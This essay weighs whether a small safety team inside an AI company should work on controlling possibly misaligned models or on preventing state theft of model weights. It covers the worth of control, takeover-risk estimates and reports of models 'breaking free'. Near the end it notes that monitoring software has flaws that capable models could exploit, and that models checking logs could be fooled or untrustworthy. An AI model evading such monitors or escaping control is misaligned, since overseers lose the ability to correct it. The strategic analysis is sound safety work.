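| Chance of theft (*t*) | Share of control's benefit destroyed (*k*) | Worth of the team's control work | Cut in the chance of theft that matches it | The same, counting others' control work |
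|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Half | 1.4 points | 14 points | 9.3 points |
| 60% | All | 0.8 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| 95% | All | 0.1 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |

In the bottom row, control is almost worthless, so security work would be the better choice if it cut the chance of theft even slightly. But this is also where the team is least likely to achieve any cut, because theft is nearly certain only when a determined state faces weak defences. A small improvement might then change nothing, since the state would try again.

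RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes a security team of about 100 people. If that team could lower the chance of theft from 60% to 20%, and each member contributed equally, ten of them would account for 4 percentage points. That is just enough to match control in the middle row if the small team counts everyone else's work. But ten researchers who study model behaviour would probably achieve less than ten security engineers. Theft also probably wouldn't destroy all of control's benefit, so the researchers would need to reduce the chance of theft by more than 4 points to match control.

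### What the calculation misses

The calculation assumes that only one company has a model worth stealing. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), the safety researcher Joshua Clymer points out that attackers can steal from whichever company has the weakest security. Suppose a second company has an equally good model and the same 60% chance of losing it. If theft destroys half of control's benefit, the team would have to cut its own company's chance of theft by 29 points instead of 14. With three such companies, the required cut would be 67 points, which is more than the company's entire 60% chance of theft. (These figures leave out *C* and assume that the thefts are independent and that a second theft adds no risk.) If theft destroys all of control's benefit, the required cut stays at 8 points, because the risk of theft from the other companies reduces the value of control and security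 by the same proportion.

Guarding one company's copy is therefore worth less than it seems, unless other companies adopt the same defences. Other companies can also adopt control methods. If three of them adopted the team's method and each gained the same 2 points, *c* would be about 8, and security work would have to achieve four times as much to match it.

*H* should count only what a theft adds to what the state could get anyway. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the official warning about distillation, which copies a model's abilities without access to its weights. *H* could be fairly small for a model already sold to the public, because the state could distill it instead.

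A measure that delays a theft by six months without preventing it has no value in the formula, though the delay may be useful. Strict security can also slow control research, which lowers *c*. An hour spent on some measures, such as better records of activity, helps with both security and control.

The team can also split its time. Each kind of work makes the other only slightly more valuable. If the team in the middle row could lower the chance of theft by 8 points by working full-time on security, but instead spent half its time on each, the interaction would add only 0.04 points. Diminishing returns are a better reason to split. The tenth person on control probably adds less than the first, while the company may have a useful two-week security task that nobody else will do.

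### What a company will give up

The formula treats the team's time as the scarce resource. If the team works inside a company, its colleagues' tolerance may run out sooner. Shlegeris discusses this limit in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Redwood Research, 2026), where a developer trades safety against usefulness, which could mean how fast it makes progress, and will sacrifice only so much usefulness. People who want more safety can invent measures that provide more safety for the same sacrifice, or get the developer to sacrifice more.

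For example, suppose a company will accept a slowdown of up to 5%. Monitoring that slows it by 1% and cuts the risk by 1 point is a better choice than an isolated network that slows it by 20% and cuts the risk by 5 points. The company would refuse the network anyway. The affordability argument applies this reasoning to SL5.

Shlegeris thinks the model fits a rushed reasonable developer. It also fits some developers that don't share the safety team's views but make concessions to safety-minded staff, perhaps because the staff might quit. If those staff can choose the concessions, they will ask for the ones that reduce the most risk for the burden they put on the developer.

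The model no longer applies when a company is trying to satisfy people with different ideas about what is dangerous, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. The company then looks for the easiest way to please them, which may do little for safety. A legal cap on the risk of an AI takeover would avoid this problem, but Shlegeris doesn't expect one. He expects companies to impose a takeover risk of something like 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that agreed with him would take much more drastic action than arguing about the cap.

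In these cases he would rank measures by how hard it is to get a company to adopt them. Cost to the company matters, but it may matter less than whether people understand the request, who happens to like it, and whether anyone can check that the company has complied. A team might therefore achieve more with a popular measure of moderate value than with an excellent one that nobody outside the field understands.

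### Are spies an easier subject than misaligned models?

Protection against foreign spies seems to do well on this test. Most people understand theft, and the companies have already started to act. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff, and that Meta keeps its most advanced AI team in a building other employees can't enter.

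Securing AI companies also has political support. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the companies' security as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that members of both parties want NIST to write guidance against foreign distillation.

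Control gained some supporters after the incidents of summer 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to a major AI bill because of the attack on Hugging Face. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, though lawmakers criticised its approach as ad hoc. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, would have government agencies set hazard levels for loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

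Spies are probably still the easier subject to raise. But the measures Constantin describes are mostly hiring, vetting and locked doors, which don't slow research much. In Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, calls for isolated networks and tighter limits on staff access. A company willing to hire a former spy may still refuse those measures. The distillation bill is also popular, but guidance on distillation won't stop anyone from copying the weights.

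Outsiders also find it hard to check a company's security. According to Faisal, Anthropic disputes the reviews that put it at or just below SL3, saying that RAND conducted them without access to its internal systems. Stein-Perlman writes in his newsletter, AI Lab Watch, that a company can't simply demonstrate how secure it is, so its competitors will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. Shlegeris has favoured control partly because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than alignment. He doesn't compare it with security, but METR did find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring when given enough access.

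The team's best requests may be those that supporters of both kinds of work want, such as central records of activity or isolated networks for the most sensitive work. It should be careful about relying on fear of foreign spies alone, because a frightened company might shut non-citizens out of its most important projects or take away the safety team's access to the newest model.

### Asking for bigger sacrifices

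Shlegeris has become less keen on the plan in *Ten people on the inside*. He still thinks it reasonably likely that a few insiders using techniques that need few resources will be an important source of safety, but he now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. He worries that looking at the problem from a company's point of view has made him think too much about what people with little influence can do and too little about how to bring about major change.

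Shlegeris doesn't say that state-proof security should be one of those sacrifices, but his change of mind weakens the affordability argument, which depends on the safety budget being small. Greenblatt also thinks a bigger budget could help a lot. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he has written that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

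Shah, the Google DeepMind researcher, is sceptical of pressing companies for promises. According to Wiblin's summary of Shah's interview for 80,000 Hours, Shah wants the safety community to build expert oversight, speed up AI governance and do practical research that companies will use. On that view, the team should mostly avoid projects like SL5, which depend on management keeping a costly promise for years. Much control work doesn't depend on such a promise.

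### Clymer's case for preparing early

Clymer ranks security much higher than the affordability argument implies. His plan is for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma, which is within a few months of the leading models and cares only about preventing AI, or people using AI, from overthrowing democratic governments. Clymer says that until AI makes software research about three times faster, Magma should improve its models as fast as it can and spend most of its safety resources preparing for later dangers. His top three preparations are raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to have AI do safety research, and preparing extreme security.

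Clymer chose them by considering how much each measure improves safety for the resources it takes, how easily other developers could use it, and how much it benefits from an early start. Extreme security benefits greatly from an early start because companies may not find the political will for strict measures until less than two years before AI becomes extremely dangerous. Clymer therefore wants research on how to add such measures quickly to existing systems. He knew of no serious attempt to work this out.

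He would also have Magma negotiate with chip makers over security features and bring in government agencies while it is still designing its defences. Those agencies have years of experience breaking into companies, so they can test the defences properly. Clymer thinks the weights will probably matter more than research ideas once AI can do research, because whoever steals the model can use it to produce new ideas. He says he is not a security expert and that his rankings are tentative.

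Clymer's plan is compatible with a good deal of control work. He lists getting ready to have AI do safety research ahead of security, and better control measures are part of getting ready. He also thinks Magma should not yet accept a slowdown of more than about 5%, so he is asking it to prepare extreme security but not yet adopt it. Magma is also a whole company, so it can bargain with a chip maker, whereas ten of its employees probably can't.

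Part of the plan may already be out of date. Clymer would put preparation first until AI makes software research three times faster, which he guessed would make AI progress as a whole about 1.5 times faster. Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. If the two measures are comparable, Anthropic has passed Clymer's point, and the risks from its current models deserve a larger share of its effort. Clymer's advice for what to do after that point is less definite. He says Magma should choose a coordinated pause if one is plausible. Otherwise it should keep going if it is among the leaders, or spend heavily on safety and let the others overtake it if it is falling far behind.

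### Making it possible to switch on SL5 later

Stein-Perlman suggests a middle course, in which a company doesn't bear the cost of SL5 alone but can switch it on quickly when it's needed. The company would have to start preparing well before then, because compressing the preparation into less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. Stein-Perlman bases this on conversations with security specialists and says he doesn't know the details.

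Like the SL5 Task Force, he would have companies start with the slow work, especially work that AI won't speed up much, and with anything that has to be in place before AI can take over the rest.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after AI has automated AI research. MATS, a research training programme, reports that the task force is building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. In a proposal for a government programme, published by IFP, Nevo argues that developing the security tools doesn't by itself slow AI progress. The programme's pilot facilities could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered only after training that the model needed protection.

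The preparation is wasted if the company never switches SL5 on. Suppose SL5 would lower the chance of theft from 60% to 20%. With *H* at 10 points, that is worth 4 points. If there is a one in five chance that the company switches it on in time, the preparation is worth 0.8 points, the same as the team's control work in the middle row of the table. But other people have to do most of that preparation. If the team's ten members contributed a tenth of it, their share would be 0.08 points.

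A small team could do better by finding small tasks that larger ones depend on. It could list the experiments that safety researchers will need to run inside a secured network, so that the network's designers can allow for them. It could move some of its work into a prototype of the network and measure how much the work slows down. It could also press its company to start talking to chip makers now, as Thiergart and colleagues advise.

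In a ten-person team made up mostly of people who study models, it seems reasonable for one or two to work on preventing weight theft while the rest work on control. The exact number is a guess, but it is low because other people are already working towards SL5, while a careless company may have nobody else working on control.

### What would change the split

A team with several experienced security engineers should put more of its effort into security, because it could reduce the chance of theft more in the same time. Some of those engineers might achieve even more at the task force, where their work could help every leading company. A control researcher who retrained as a security engineer would lose months and give up the skill her company is least likely to replace.

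Outside funding could be a reason for the team to do less security work itself. A donor can pay engineers anywhere to build security tools that all developers can use, but can't easily buy access to a company's unreleased model. *Ten people on the inside* predicts that far more people worried about catastrophe will be outside the company than inside it. If those outsiders can fund security work, the inside team should save its time for work that needs its access.

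Government help could have a similar effect. Nevo's proposal would have the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws and insiders' passwords, and require companies to fix what they find quickly. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". If the government required SL5 and helped to build it, ten researchers would add little beyond making sure that safety research could continue under the new rules. Before the government decides, a few people who can show officials what the newest models can do might have much more influence.

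AI timelines matter most for slow projects. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, a chip feature that arrives in 2029 will be too late for the first such models, so the team should favour control and security measures that take months. If that kind of AI is ten years away, slow projects have time to become useful, and much of the control work done on today's models may be obsolete before it is needed.

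AI that speeds up security work could eventually make SL5 much cheaper. Clymer imagines models that check every log file and every staff action, but he warns that this could fail if attackers can fool the models or if the models are untrustworthy. The risk of untrustworthy models is a reason for the team to work on control now, even if security matters more in the end.

Attackers will have help from AI models too. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported that participants in a bug-hunting programme had used one company's model to break into another's product. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay worries that models with better hacking skills could undo many of the gains from low-effort control techniques, because the monitoring software has flaws that a model could exploit. If so, the ten team members will have to spend some of the time they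 set aside for control on securing their own tools.
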